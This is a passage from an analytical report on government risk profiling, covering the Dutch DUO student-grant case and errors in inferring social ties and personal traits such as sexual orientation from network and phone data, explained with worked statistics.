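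Journalists uncovered the pattern in June 2023 by surveying more than 80 lawyers. Students from migrant backgrounds made up 97% of those accused of fraud in the lawyers' cases, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted*. Students who hire a lawyer may differ from others whom DUO accused, so this figure does not measure how much more often DUO selected students from migrant backgrounds. The finding still led the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, to suspend the risk profile and switch to random checks.

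The accountancy firm PwC then investigated for the government and confirmed indirect discrimination. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that PwC also blamed DUO's staff for carrying out more checks in areas where relatively many immigrants lived. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* quotes PwC's finding that as early as 2010, people knew that staff mainly chose vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits, but nobody re-examined the profile in response to such warnings.

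Staff made choices after the rule had produced its scores, so the figures from the lawyers' cases can't isolate the rule's effect. Better evidence came from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that obtained totals by migration background from the national statistics office. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that Dijkgraaf told parliament this work "suggests that the bias was even more pronounced than we thought".

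Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), from Algorithm Audit and several universities, later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on origin. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, they used DUO's records on 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. Their program starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits the group in which risk classifications vary most. The group with the most bias contained more vocational students, more students living near their parents, and more students aged 15–18 or 25–50. These traits matched those of the students with a non-European migration background whom the profile had disadvantaged.

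The method could give an auditor a starting point when the law restricts data on ethnicity. In this case, though, the program largely recovered the criteria that DUO had written into its rule. Recognizing that the cluster was related to migration still required the national statistics or a well-informed guess.

DUO used the profile to score more than 350,000 students before dropping it. In 2024 the education minister apologized on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

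DUO's rule shows that proxy effects can arise without machine optimization. People wrote it by hand, and the surviving documents do not record who chose the criteria or why. The rule was simple enough that anyone at DUO could have read all three criteria in a few seconds, but the pattern still lasted for more than ten years.

### The case for scores

Supporters of risk scoring argue that authorities can't check everyone, and that a good score finds more abuse with fewer checks. DUO's figures support this better than either city's. According to Amnesty International, 28% to 39% of checks on students selected with the profile found an improper grant, compared with 3.6% to 3.8% of random checks. To find 300 improper grants, DUO would have needed about 8,100 random checks, 7,800 of them on students who were entitled to their money. With the profile, it needed 770 to 1,070 checks, including 470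 to 770 on students who were entitled to their money.

Those figures probably overstate how well the rule worked, because staff also helped decide whom to check. When Algorithm Audit tested the criteria on random samples, it found no statistical support for using age or type of education. Only distance from the parents' home predicted improper grants, but the auditors rejected it because it was a strong proxy for migration background. The higher success rate must therefore have come largely from distance, staff's choices, or both.

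Early detection can also help people who are being overpaid. The city of Rotterdam pointed out that the longer overpayments continue, the more unpleasant the outcome is for the recipient.

Amsterdam's caseworkers and DUO's staff both had biases, so removing a score does not remove discrimination if officials then choose people by instinct. Scores also have the advantage that outsiders can test them. Journalists could run Rotterdam's model on thousands of records with one trait changed, which nobody can do with an official's judgment. But authorities have to allow such tests, and of the dozens of cities that Lighthouse Reports contacted, only Rotterdam gave it that level of access.

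Random checks treat everyone alike and, unlike targeted checks, measure how common abuse is, but they disturb many blameless people. In Rotterdam, 21% of random checks found something and the model improved on that only slightly, so random checks look like a realistic replacement. For student grants, fewer than 4% of random checks found something, so giving up targeting would disturb many more blameless people for each violation found. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a framework that requires checking whether a profile finds more violations than random checks alone.

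### Amnesty's call for a ban

In June 2026 Amnesty International called on governments to ban risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. Its *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) specifies that the ban should cover simple rules as well as machine learning, and should apply even when humans make the final decisions. Such a ban would therefore cover all three Dutch systems.

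The longer report draws on 133 academic publications and argues that a better success rate than random selection does not justify profiling. Even by DUO's best figure, more than 60% of the checks fell on students who had done nothing wrong, and disproportionately on those from marginalized groups. Statistical corrections can at best spread such errors more evenly. Amnesty argues that random samples do not solve the problem either, because they correct only for how investigators chose people, not for the inequalities that affect how people live and what officials record about them.

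Amnesty overstates some of its statistical claims. It says that when an offense is very rare, almost any targeted selection is guaranteed to beat random checks. But picking students by birthday would do no better than chance, however rare the offense, so DUO's selection must have contained real information to beat random checks. Amnesty also says that authorities should assume a correlation is spurious until they have established its cause. A correlation that holds up in new random samples can predict well even if nobody knows why. It is more likely to fail when circumstances change, though, and Amsterdam's pilot shows that a model can perform much worse on live cases than on past ones.

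Amnesty's objection to treating people as suspects because of what similar people have done is much harder to answer, because it would apply even to an accurate system. A student who follows every rule cannot lower a score based on age, college and address. Amnesty adds that European courts have rejected purely budgetary or administrative reasons for unequal treatment, which weakens the argument that limited staff justifies it.

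Under the proposed ban, authorities could still investigate specific evidence, such as income that an employer reported but the claimant did not. They could also check people at random and simplify the rules so that claimants make fewer mistakes. The line between evidence and profiling is not always clear, however. Amnesty accepts checks based on factual discrepancies, but it criticizes selecting everyone with duplicate benefit claims as too broad, since few of them will turn out to be guilty. A claim to live independently two streets from one's parents is similarly hard to classify.

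A month earlier, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism, had reached a similar conclusion in a report on profiling by government, published on May 7, 2026. Amnesty quotes its finding that convincing evidence of profiling's efficiency is "largely lacking", and says the commission recommended alternatives such as random selection. On June 10, member of parliament Beckerman proposed a motion asking the government to carry out the commission's advice (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026).

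The government has not yet taken a position on that advice. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government (2026) said it would respond to the profiling report in its reply to the commission's final report, which also recommends ending profiling. In 2025, the national police rejected narrower advice from their scientific advisers, who told them to stop trying to predict individuals' behavior. Police leaders called the recommendation "understandable" but said they could not ignore developments in AI.

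## Errors in working out who is connected to whom

The Dutch systems scored people mainly on their own circumstances. Scoring people on their contacts takes an extra step, because almost no agency has a list of who knows whom. It has records of phone calls, shared addresses, or phones that were in the same place at the same time, and its analysts read each of these as a relationship. Some of the calls are wrong numbers, and some of the phones belong to strangers on the same bus. *Awful errors and how to amend them*, a textbook chapter on network data, adds that ties can exist without being "meaningful". (Guessing people's traits from ties that are certain is a separate problem.)

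### Eight Wednesdays of phone data

Newman (2017), in *Network structure from rich but noisy data*, estimated how often this kind of inference is wrong. He used phone data showing which pairs of 96 students at an American university were near each other at some point on each of eight consecutive Wednesdays in 2005.

Strangers can be near each other by chance, and friends can go a day without meeting, so Newman described the data with three numbers. The true positive rate, α, is the chance that the phones of a connected pair record them together on a given day. The false positive rate, β, is that chance for an unconnected pair. The density, ρ, is the share of all pairs that are connected.

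Newman had no list of the true ties, so he estimated all three numbers from the phone data. His program starts with guesses for the numbers and uses them to calculate the probability of a tie for each pair. It then recalculates the numbers from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. The final estimates were α = 0.4242, β = 0.0043 and ρ = 0.0335.

Anyone using the data needs to know the false discovery rate, which is the share of observed ties that are false. A share ρ of all pairs are connected and the phones catch a share α of those, so correctly observed ties make up ρα of all pairs. Unconnected pairs make up 1 − ρ, and the phones record a share β of them anyway. Therefore

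false discovery rate = (1 − ρ)β / (ρα + (1 − ρ)β),

which comes to about 23%.

The share of recorded ties that are false is this high because real ties are rare, as smugglers were in the earlier example. The 96 students form 4,560 pairs, of which about 153 are connected and 4,407 are not. On an average day, the phones record about 65 real ties and 19 false ones, so 19 of the 84 recorded ties, or 23%, are false. The phones miss the other 88, or 58% of the real ties, since most people don't see all their friends every day.

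In a larger population, each person knows a smaller share of the others. If that share were a tenth as high and the error rates stayed the same, 75% of the observed ties would be false. But strangers in a larger population also cross paths less often, so the real figure would probably be lower.

### More data can make the list worse

Repeated measurement helps a great deal if analysts count how often each pair appears. In Newman's model, the odds of a tie after E sightings in N days are

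ρ/(1 − ρ) × (α/β)^E × ((1 − α)/(1 − β))^(N − E).

Each sighting of a pair together multiplies the odds of a tie by about 99, and each day without one multiplies them by about 0.58. One sighting, taken alone, makes a tie 77% likely. If the pair isn't seen together on the other seven Wednesdays, the probability drops to 7%, because real friends would probably have met again. If they are seen together on two of the eight Wednesdays, the probability is 93%.

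The rule for turning sightings into ties therefore matters more than the amount of data. At Newman's rates, a list of every pair seen together at least once in eight days would contain about 151 real ties and 149 false ones. About half the list would be wrong, compared with 23% after one day. Requiring two sightings would leave about 140 real ties and 2 false ones. An agency that adds every contact to its files and never deletes any is using the one-sighting rule.

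Suppose ten of the students are on a watch list, and the university scores the others by whether they have been near any of the ten. A student who knows none of them has a 4% chance of a false match on one day and a 29% chance over eight days. Requiring two sightings with the same person cuts the eight-day chance to about 0.5%.

These figures assume that chance meetings are independent from day to day and equally likely for all unconnected pairs. Two strangers who attend the same Wednesday lecture break both assumptions. Their phones would record them together every week, and the model would put the probability of a tie between them close to 1. Newman's "real" ties are also inferred by his model, not confirmed by the students as friendships. Newman argues in *Estimating network structure from unreliable measurements* (2018) that other methods also make assumptions, but often leave them implicit.

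Asking people who they know is also an imperfect check. Newman applied a similar model to a survey in which American high school students named their friends, and estimated that about one in three reported friendships did not exist. He inferred this largely from cases where two students disagreed about whether they were friends, so the figure partly reflects different ideas of what a friend is.

### Nearness and friendship

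Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues (2018) studied nearly 1,000 students in Copenhagen whose phones recorded where they were and whom they called. In February 2014, 72,570 pairs of these students spent time near each other, but only 412 pairs phoned each other. Many of the other pairs were "familiar strangers", who shared lectures and cafeterias without being friends. Pairs who phoned each other spent more time together in small groups, met at less regular times and visited each other's homes more. Combining several months of data made it easier to predict who phoned whom.

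Phone records miss some friendships because some friends use other channels. The pairs who commented on each other's Facebook posts were mostly different from the pairs who called or texted. An analyst who switches from one source to the other therefore gets a different network of the same people.

Analysts can also filter out weak evidence, but this removes real contacts too. Bluetooth, which phones use to detect each other, reaches 5 to 10 meters, far enough to link people at different tables. Sekara and Lehmann (2014), in *The Strength of Friendship Ties in Proximity Sensor Data*, discarded weak signals in a study of 134 students. This removed 1,159 pairs whose phones detected each other less than once a day on average and 387 pairs who were together more often.

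Researchers disagree about how well physical nearness predicts friendship. Eagle, Pentland and Lazer (2009), in *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data*, reported inferring 95% of the friendships in the phone study that Newman later used. Malik, Doryab and colleagues (2020), in *Can Smartphone Co-locations Detect Friendship?*, object that this work used nine months of combined data to model friendships students reported in the first month, and did not test the model on separate data. When they averaged their own data in a similar way, friends and non-friends also looked very different from each other, but the pattern was useless for classifying new cases.

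Malik and colleagues followed 48 members of an American college fraternity for nine weeks. They asked the men who their friends were, then trained classifiers on 2,513 features based on the locations of the men's phones, such as how far apart two men were at night. They divided the records into training and test sets in three ways: at random, with all of a pair's records in the same set, and by time, with the earlier weeks for training and the later ones for testing.

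| Test | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "not friends" | Friendships found | Predicted friendships that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 80.1% | 77.4% | 21% | 69% |
| Pairs kept together | 79.2% | 77.4% | 17% | 65% |
| Earlier weeks to later | 79.1% | 77.9% | 11% | 68% |
| Earlier weeks to later, 19 features | 79.2% | 77.9% | 23% | 58% |

An accuracy of 80% is barely better than answering "not friends" every time would achieve. The classifiers missed more than three quarters of the friendships, and about a third or more of the friendships they predicted were wrong. Malik and colleagues describe their best result as 30% above a random baseline, but this refers to a correlation score of 0.30, not 30% more correct answers.

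The results also depended on modeling choices. Testing on later weeks, which is closest to how an agency would use such a system, roughly halved the share of friendships found compared with a random split. Using only the 19 most consistently useful features doubled that share, but more of the predicted friendships were false. When the researchers tried to detect changes in friendship, one type of model never predicted a change, and another predicted some but did no better than always predicting "no change". The sample was small and the location data had many gaps, so better data might give better results.

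### What each error does to a person's score

*Measurement error in network data* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes six ways network data can be wrong, including missing and false ties. To follow their effects in a simple score, suppose customs counts how many smugglers on file each person is in contact with, and investigates anyone with three or more.

| Error | Example | Effect on scores |
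|---|---|---|
| Missing tie | A driver and a smuggler talk through an app that customs can't monitor | The driver's score is one too low |
| False tie | Somebody dials a wrong number and reaches a smuggler | The caller's score is one too high |
| Missing person | Customs has no record of one smuggler | Everyone who knows him scores one too low |
| False person | A clerk enters a storage company's switchboard as a smuggler | Everyone who calls the company scores one too high |
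| Two people merged | Two men have the same name and birthday | The shared record has both men's contacts |
| One person split | A smuggler uses two phones | Four contacts can become two on each record, so neither reaches three |

Merging two people's records is especially bad for someone who shares a name with a suspicious stranger, because the stranger's contacts are added to their record. It can also affect people who don't share a name with anyone suspicious. In the original smuggling example, 5% of people who were not smugglers had called a number on file. If customs merged the records of two such people at random, the joint record would show a call 9.75% of the time. A phone that changes hands, as can happen in war, also merges its users' records.

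Wang and colleagues simulated all six errors in an online social network and a network of citations between publications. They tracked four measures. Degree is the number of ties a person has, and eigenvector centrality is higher for people whose contacts are well connected. The clustering coefficient is the share of a person's contacts who know each other, and constraint measures how much those contacts overlap.

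Wang and colleagues concluded that a network measure's resistance to error depends on how the measure works. Earlier researchers had thought that measures drawing on more of the network were less resistant. Degree and the clustering coefficient both use only a person's immediate surroundings, but a false tie can affect them differently. If someone has five contacts who all know each other, adding a false contact who knows none of them raises the person's degree from five to six but lowers their clustering coefficient from 100% to 67%.

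Measures of who links separate groups can change far more. Betweenness counts how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. If two groups of 50 people are each fully connected internally but have no connection to each other, everyone's betweenness is zero. If someone in one group then dials a wrong number and reaches someone in the other, the caller and the person who answers each lie on the only shortest route between 2,450 pairs of people. An analyst looking for go-betweens would pick out both.

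The structure of the network also matters, though studies disagree about how. Wang and colleagues found that most errors did more damage in networks where a few people have very many ties and where contacts tend to know each other. In *Assessing the impact of sampling bias on node centralities*, Salehzadeh-Yazdi and Hütt (2025) found that rankings changed least in artificial networks with a few highly connected members. However, the only error they tested was removing ties, and they used a partly different set of measures. Their artificial networks also connected about a tenth of all pairs or more, compared with 3% among Newman's students, so their result may not apply to ordinary social networks.

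### When random errors are harmless

Some measures of how central a person is in a network stay fairly accurate when errors are random. *On the sensitivity of centrality metrics* describes an experiment by Costenbader and Valente, who took smaller and smaller random samples from networks. Eigenvector centrality and in-degree, the number of people who name someone as a contact, stayed highly correlated with their original values, while the correlations for some other measures fell faster. Borgatti and colleagues randomly added and deleted people and ties, and found that accuracy declined predictably as errors increased.

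These results make sense because random losses take a similar share of ties from everyone, which roughly preserves the ranking. They are reassuring for a researcher who wants to know what kind of people are well connected, but less so for someone close to a threshold. If customs randomly loses 10% of ties, a person with exactly three contacts on file has a 27% chance of falling below the three-contact threshold.

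Errors in real network data are often not random. Salehzadeh-Yazdi and Hütt simulated six patterns of missing ties. The most damaging were those in which the missing ties depended on a trait of the network's members, or followed chains from one member to the next, as can happen when researchers study something and then its neighbors. The real networks they used were biological, but police also collect data in chains when they investigate a suspect, then the suspect's friends, then the friends' friends.

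### Errors that fall unevenly on minorities

In *Simulating systematic bias in attributed social networks* (2020), Stamm, Neuhäuser and colleagues tested how missing ties affect a minority group. They simulated networks of 10,000 people, a tenth of them from the minority, and measured the minority's share of the 100 people with the most ties. Removing ties uniformly at random did not change that share, but removing them unevenly could raise or lower it sharply.

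Suppose group membership has no effect on who knows whom. Someone in either group with 20 contacts then has, on average, 18 from the majority and 2 from the minority. Two equally connected people can still look very different in the data.

| What the data miss | Contacts recorded for a minority member | Contacts recorded for a majority member |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Half of all ties | 10 | 10 |
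| Half of the ties between groups | 11 | 19 |
| Half of the ties within groups | 19 | 11 |

Whether a high rank helps or harms someone depends on its use. It might lead to a job offer in recruitment, or an investigation in policing.

The effect also depends on homophily, the tendency of people to form ties within their own group. In the simulations where most ties were between groups, even mild uneven errors changed the minority's share of the top ranks. When people mostly kept to their own group, few minority members ranked highly to begin with, and only severe losses made much difference. Stamm and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in five real networks, with some exceptions.

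Their experiments covered only missing ties, but false ties can also be unevenly distributed. In the watch list example, a student who knew nobody on the list had a 29% chance of a false match over eight days. In a crowded district where strangers cross paths three times as often, the chance would be 65%. Like the uneven surveillance that Pollanen modeled, this would give people in one place worse scores for the same behavior.

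### When scores travel along several ties

Some systems pass suspicion from a person to their contacts, and then to the contacts' contacts. Forecasts of epidemics work in a similar way, and they can be extremely sensitive to missing ties between people. In *Non-robustness of Diffusion Estimates on Networks with Measurement Error* (Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2024), economists simulated the spread of diseases, information and technology. When the data missed about one tie for every twenty people, the forecasts of the number of people reached were 22% to 83% too low.

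A disease can cross a single missed tie into an area the forecaster is not watching. Nobody there has had it yet, so it spreads quickly and soon crosses other missed ties. The errors accumulate even if each missed tie leads only to a neighboring town.

Routine data cleaning can cause the same problem. The economists used travel data to build a network of census areas in California and Nevada, connecting two areas only if enough people had traveled between them. Raising the minimum from five travelers to six made the forecast nearly 56 percentage points too low. Deleting the same number of connections at random made it more than 76 points too low, so random errors are not always harmless. Researchers could still estimate the disease's basic reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, but they could not predict from it where the disease would spread.

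Even with a perfect map of the network, a small error in the starting point can cause large mistakes. When Chandrasekhar and colleagues moved the first case elsewhere within the nearest 1% of one simulated network, 31% of the alternative starting points led to large errors about who would catch the disease. The study did not test suspicion scores, but a system that spreads suspicion over several steps could have the same weakness. If police mistake one of the suspect's contacts for the suspect, the system may flag largely different people a few steps away.

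Developers can check how sensitive their scores are to errors in the recorded network. *Influence of measurement errors on networks* suggests applying a suspected error to that network several times, for example by deleting a random 10% of ties, and measuring how much the scores change. This is easy to do, but developers have to guess what kind of error they have. As Stamm and colleagues point out, it is generally impossible to find and correct the errors in a single snapshot of a network without strong assumptions about how the network formed.

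Average effects are easier to estimate than individual ties. *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026) reports simulations, including some with 15% of ties swapped at random, in which statisticians could recover how strongly people influence their contacts if the noisy data preserved the network's broad structure. This would help a researcher studying how much contacts matter in general, but customs could not use it to find which calls in its files were wrong numbers.

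## Errors in guessing what people are from their contacts

An analyst with a complete and accurate record of who is connected to whom still has to guess what those people are like. The usual approach assumes homophily, the tendency of people to resemble their contacts. Researchers have tested it mostly on social media, where many users state their sex, politics or sexual orientation. They can hide some of these answers from a classifier and then check its guesses against them.

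### Sexual orientation from a list of friends

In *Gaydar* (2009), MIT students Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree tried to predict men's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends. According to FlowingData, a statistics blog, they analyzed 4,080 profiles from the university's network and found that gay men had around seven times more gay friends than straight men did. They then trained a logistic regression to estimate whether a man was gay from the share of his friends who said they were gay. On test data, it misclassified 17% of gay men as straight and 22% of straight men as gay.

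Gay men were rare in the data, which makes those error rates less tolerable than they look. DaniWeb, a technology site, reports that the students analyzed 1,544 men who identified as straight, 33 as gay and 21 as bisexual. Applying the error rates to the straight and gay men gives the following results.

| | Gay men | Straight men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled gay | 27 | 340 | 367 |
| Labeled straight | 6 | 1,204 | 1,210 |

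Only about 7% of the men the classifier labels gay are gay. It makes 346 mistakes, while labeling every man straight would make 33. The classifier is meant to identify gay men, but in effect it identifies men with openly gay friends, most of whom are straight. By the formula Pollanen used for pretrial tools, the "gay" label would need a likelihood ratio of about 47 to be right half the time, but its ratio is 3.8.

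The students also tried the program on ten men who had not declared their orientation but whom they personally knew to be gay. Times Higher Education's *Too much information* reports that the program predicted all ten to be gay. The test included no straight men, so a program that labeled everyone gay would have done just as well.

A systematic review, *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found seven studies that inferred sexual orientation from digital traces, and only two of them used network data.

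### Why an AUC of 0.88 can go with mostly wrong guesses

A much larger study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who had 170 each on average. Users click Like to endorse a page, a band or a product. A Like connects someone to a page instead of a person, but it also groups them with everyone else who liked that page. The researchers compressed each volunteer's Likes into at most 100 summary numbers and trained a model on those.

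| What the model had to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black and white users | 0.95 |
| Men and women | 0.93 |
| Gay and straight men | 0.88 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 |
| Gay and straight women | 0.75 |
| Users whose parents did and did not separate before they were 21 | 0.60 |

Fewer than 5% of the users labeled gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The model relied instead on popular pages that were weaker signs that a user was gay, such as Britney Spears's.

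Kosinski and colleagues describe an AUC of 0.88 as meaning that their model can tell gay and straight men apart "in 88% of cases". Each case is a pair of one gay and one straight man, and nobody using such a model would get the men in pairs. According to their profiles, 4.3% of the men in the study were gay, so there were about 22 straight men for every gay one.

If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 means that the two averages are 1.66 standard deviations apart. A threshold low enough to flag 80% of gay men would then also flag about 21% of straight men. Among 10,000 men, the model would flag 344 of the 430 gay men and about 1,970 of the 9,570 straight men, so its precision, the share of flagged men who are gay, would be 15%. Raising the threshold until the model flags only half of the gay men would increase precision to about 32%.

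Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions, including incorrect ones, could threaten someone's freedom or even life. If a government that punished homosexuality used this model, most of the people it accused would be straight.

### When friends reveal nothing but their friends do

Some traits are hard to guess from friends because people don't choose friends based on those traits. In *All liaisons are dangerous when all your friends are known to us* (2010), the simplest method of guessing traits from contacts identified 96% of Republicans but only 11% of women. A person's contacts may therefore reveal little about their sex.

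Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, showed that friends of friends can reveal a person's gender even when the person's friends don't. This is because some people strongly tend to befriend women, and others men, whatever their own gender. Altenburger and Ugander call this tendency monophily, for "love of one".

Suppose that half of a college's students are women. Half of the men and half of the women mostly befriend women, who make up 80% of their friends. The other students mostly befriend men, in the same proportion. There is no gender homophily, because both men and women have 50% female friends on average. Knowing that most of Kim's friends are women therefore doesn't help an analyst guess Kim's gender. But if one of Kim's friends mostly befriends women, Kim is 80% likely to be a woman, because 80% of that friend's friends are. If Kim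 has five friends and the analyst knows which gender each of them prefers to befriend, guessing the gender that most of them prefer is right 94% of the time.

Real preferences are weaker. Altenburger and Ugander analyzed 2005 Facebook friendships at 97 American colleges and found only slight gender homophily, but at every college the gender mix of students' friends varied more than chance would explain. At Amherst College, the extra variation was about what one would see if half the students had 60% female friends and the other half had 40%. Guessing a person's gender from one such friend's preference would be right only 60% of the time. Going by the majority of 101 friends would be right 98% of the time, by the same arithmetic as redundant encoding. Real accuracy would be lower, because an analyst has to estimate each friend's preference from incomplete data and friends' preferences may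 overlap.

When the researchers hid some students' genders, methods based on friends of friends predicted them considerably better than methods based on friends. In simulated networks with monophily but no homophily, friends had no predictive value, while friends of friends still predicted gender well. The researchers chose whose genders to hide at random, so the results may be less informative about people who choose to hide theirs.

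An ordinary classifier can use this pattern even if nobody designed it to. One method tested, called LINK, treats friendship with each person as a separate yes-or-no feature. If most of a student's known friends are women, training makes friendship with that student count toward a prediction of "woman". A customs service that used individual phone numbers as features would get a similar result, since most people who call an obstetrician are women, whatever the obstetrician's sex. A designer who checked only whether people mostly call others of their own sex could wrongly conclude that the call data were safe.

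Graph neural networks, which score people partly by combining their contacts' features, can also make a weak proxy stronger. For example, a feature might be present in 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size. A person's own feature then correctly identifies their group 60% of the time. If 80% of everyone's contacts belong to their own group, the feature is present in 56% of the first group's contacts and 44% of the second's. Each contact is weaker evidence than the person's own record, but the majority of 21 contacts correctly identifies the person's group about 71% of the time, even if the person's own feature is deleted.

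### People who share nothing themselves

When users of a social network upload their address books, the company learns some of the contacts of people without accounts. Researchers use the term "shadow profile" for the information a company could infer about such a person.

In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) tested how much people's contacts could reveal about them, using about 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, an early social network. Their classifier used the traits of people's friends, and of others further away in the network, to place each person in one of six categories that combined gender with an interest in men, women or both.

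They began with users who had an account but kept this information private. Gay women made up 2% of the users in the test. When the classifier labeled someone a gay woman, it was right up to 60% of the time (its precision), but it found only 2% to 4% of the gay women (its recall). The program in *Gaydar* had the opposite problem, finding most gay men but labeling far too many straight men gay.

Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so researchers studying people without accounts could treat later members as outsiders and see what earlier members' data revealed about them. In one test, 60% of people had joined and 90% of those shared their contacts. The classifier put 52% of outsiders with at least one friend on the site in the right category. Guessing "straight man" for everybody would have been right almost as often, because straight men made up 47% of the users who had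 stated an interest.

The classifier did do better than chance on smaller groups. When about a tenth of their known friends were gay men, it identified 9% of the gay men who were not on the site, while random guesses in proportion to each category's size would have found about 4%. It identified clearly more of them when that share was between 20% and 50%. A gay man who stayed off the site was therefore more exposed if he had many openly gay friends on it.

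Garcia's later study, *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (2017), predicted outsiders' relationship status as well as their sexual orientation. He found that the size of the network and its members' willingness to share contacts multiplied each other's effect, probably because a company sees an outsider's tie to a friend only if that friend has joined *and* shared an address book. If half of an outsider's 20 friends have joined and half of those share, the company sees five ties. If both proportions are 90%, it sees about 16. Garcia cautioned that his findings do not mean platforms are building shadow profiles, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*.

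Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, found that the contacts of a social network's members could be used to infer a substantial proportion of the relationships between non-members. If a company then guessed a non-member's traits from these inferred relationships, mistakes about the relationships would cause mistakes about the traits.

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) concluded that a person's contacts alone provide about 95% of the achievable accuracy in predicting that person. However, the study looked at predicting the next word in someone's Twitter posts, not a trait such as religion or sexual orientation.

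Their data covered 13,905 users and about 31 million posts. For each of 927 people, they collected the posts of the 15 contacts the person mentioned most often. They estimated predictability, the highest share of each person's next words that any method could guess correctly from a given set of earlier posts.

| Earlier posts available | Predictability of the next word |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 53% |
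| Their contacts' | 61% |
| Both | 64% |
| Strangers' | 51% |

Posts from eight or nine contacts were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the person's own posts. The last three figures in the table are extrapolations to a very large number of contacts, and the 95% comes from dividing 61% by 64%. By the same calculation, strangers' posts would provide 80% of the achievable accuracy, so most of the 95% reflects ordinary English and shared topics such as the news, not anything specific to a person's friends. Contacts improved on strangers by about ten percentage points, which is good evidence that they reveal something personal, though much less than the 95% suggests.

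### Guesses by language models

Language models can now infer traits directly from what people write. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that turns a user's posts into a network of facts, each linked to the post it came from. The network describes one person and shows who knows whom only where the posts mention it. The system's guesses were wrong 13.3% of the time on SynthPAI, a benchmark of synthetic users with eight traits, and 15.4% of the time on another benchmark, PANDORA. On SynthPAI, its accuracy came within two percentage points of that of strong methods that read the text without building a network.

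The system cites posts in support of more than 98% of its guesses, so a reviewer can check them more easily than a score based on hundreds of friendships. But wrong guesses can cite posts too. If the 98% figure applies to SynthPAI, at least 11% of all guesses there were wrong and still cited supporting evidence. The success rates are overall figures for traits such as age, income and occupation, so they don't show how often the system would be right when it claimed that somebody had a rare trait.

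### Measuring homophily with guessed traits

An auditor who suspects that contacts act as a proxy for ethnicity may want to know how strongly people tend to connect with others of their own ethnicity. Most networks don't record ethnicity, so researchers often guess it from people's names or photos and count how many friends appear to match.

Even random mistakes in guessing people's groups bias the estimate of how many friends share a group. Suppose there are two equal groups, 70% of each person's friends belong to that person's group, and the guess is wrong for a random 10% of people. Only about 63% of friends will then appear to share a group, because a mistake about one of two friends makes a matching pair look mixed.

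Mistakes can also cluster among friends. *Going beyond accuracy* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that labels everyone named Leslie a woman. This works for most of the population, but in a community where Leslie is usually a man's name, the mistakes fall on people who know each other. The researchers simulated networks of 4,000 people in which members of one group drew 59% of their friends from that group. A standard classifier that ignored the network understated this share by 10% to 20%. Adding each person's number of friends to its data reduced the error to about 3%. A method that predicted each person's group separately for each friendship, using data on both friends, reduced it to about 1%.

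A more accurate classifier does not necessarily give a better estimate of homophily, because the estimate depends on where the errors fall in the network. If errors vary with how many friends people have, the estimate can be too high. Guessing people's traits from their friends would also tend to inflate it, since this method is designed to give friends the same trait. An auditor who understates homophily will underestimate how much a person's contacts reveal, and may approve a network feature that is a strong proxy for the trait.

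### Traits that only seem to go together

Networks can also make two unrelated traits look connected. For example, smuggling might begin in a village at one end of a road and spread from neighbor to neighbor, becoming rarer along the way. A brand of phone might spread in the same way, also from one end. Smugglers will then be more likely than others to own that phone if both began at the same end, and less likely if they began at opposite ends. In either case, data from this road will always show an association, even though the phone has nothing to do with smuggling.

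Lee and Ogburn (2019) describe this problem in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, using a similar thought experiment. Neighbors influence each other or share a background, so a thousand villagers provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated people, but standard statistical tests treat each person as a separate piece of evidence. The direction of the resulting association is due to chance, and over many separate roads the associations would average out to zero. In ordinary confounding, by contrast, a third factor such as poverty causes both traits and pushes the association in a consistent direction.

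To measure the effect, they simulated two unrelated traits that each spread through the same network, then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the association between them. Such an interval should miss the true value, zero, 5% of the time. It missed 11% of the time when the traits spread weakly, 21% when they spread more strongly and 29% in the strongest case. Someone looking for useful features would therefore find false ones up to about six times as often as expected.

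Lee and Ogburn also looked for signs of this in the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed more than 15,000 people from one Massachusetts town and its families since 1948. Nearly all of the more than 3,000 papers based on the study treat participants as independent. Lee and Ogburn reanalyzed several influential ones and found evidence that connected participants had similar results. They could not tell whether any particular conclusion was false, but the statistical methods behind it relied on the doubtful assumption of independence.

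A classifier trained on the villagers would learn that owners of the phone are more likely, or less likely, to be smugglers. Testing it on other villagers from the same road would seem to confirm this, because they belong to the same network. On another road, the association could just as easily be reversed. Lee and Ogburn suggest checking for this problem with Moran's I, which tests whether connected people are more alike than they would be if the values were shuffled at random. They know of no general solution for data from a single network, but customs could at least test the classifier on several unconnected roads before using it.

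## Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

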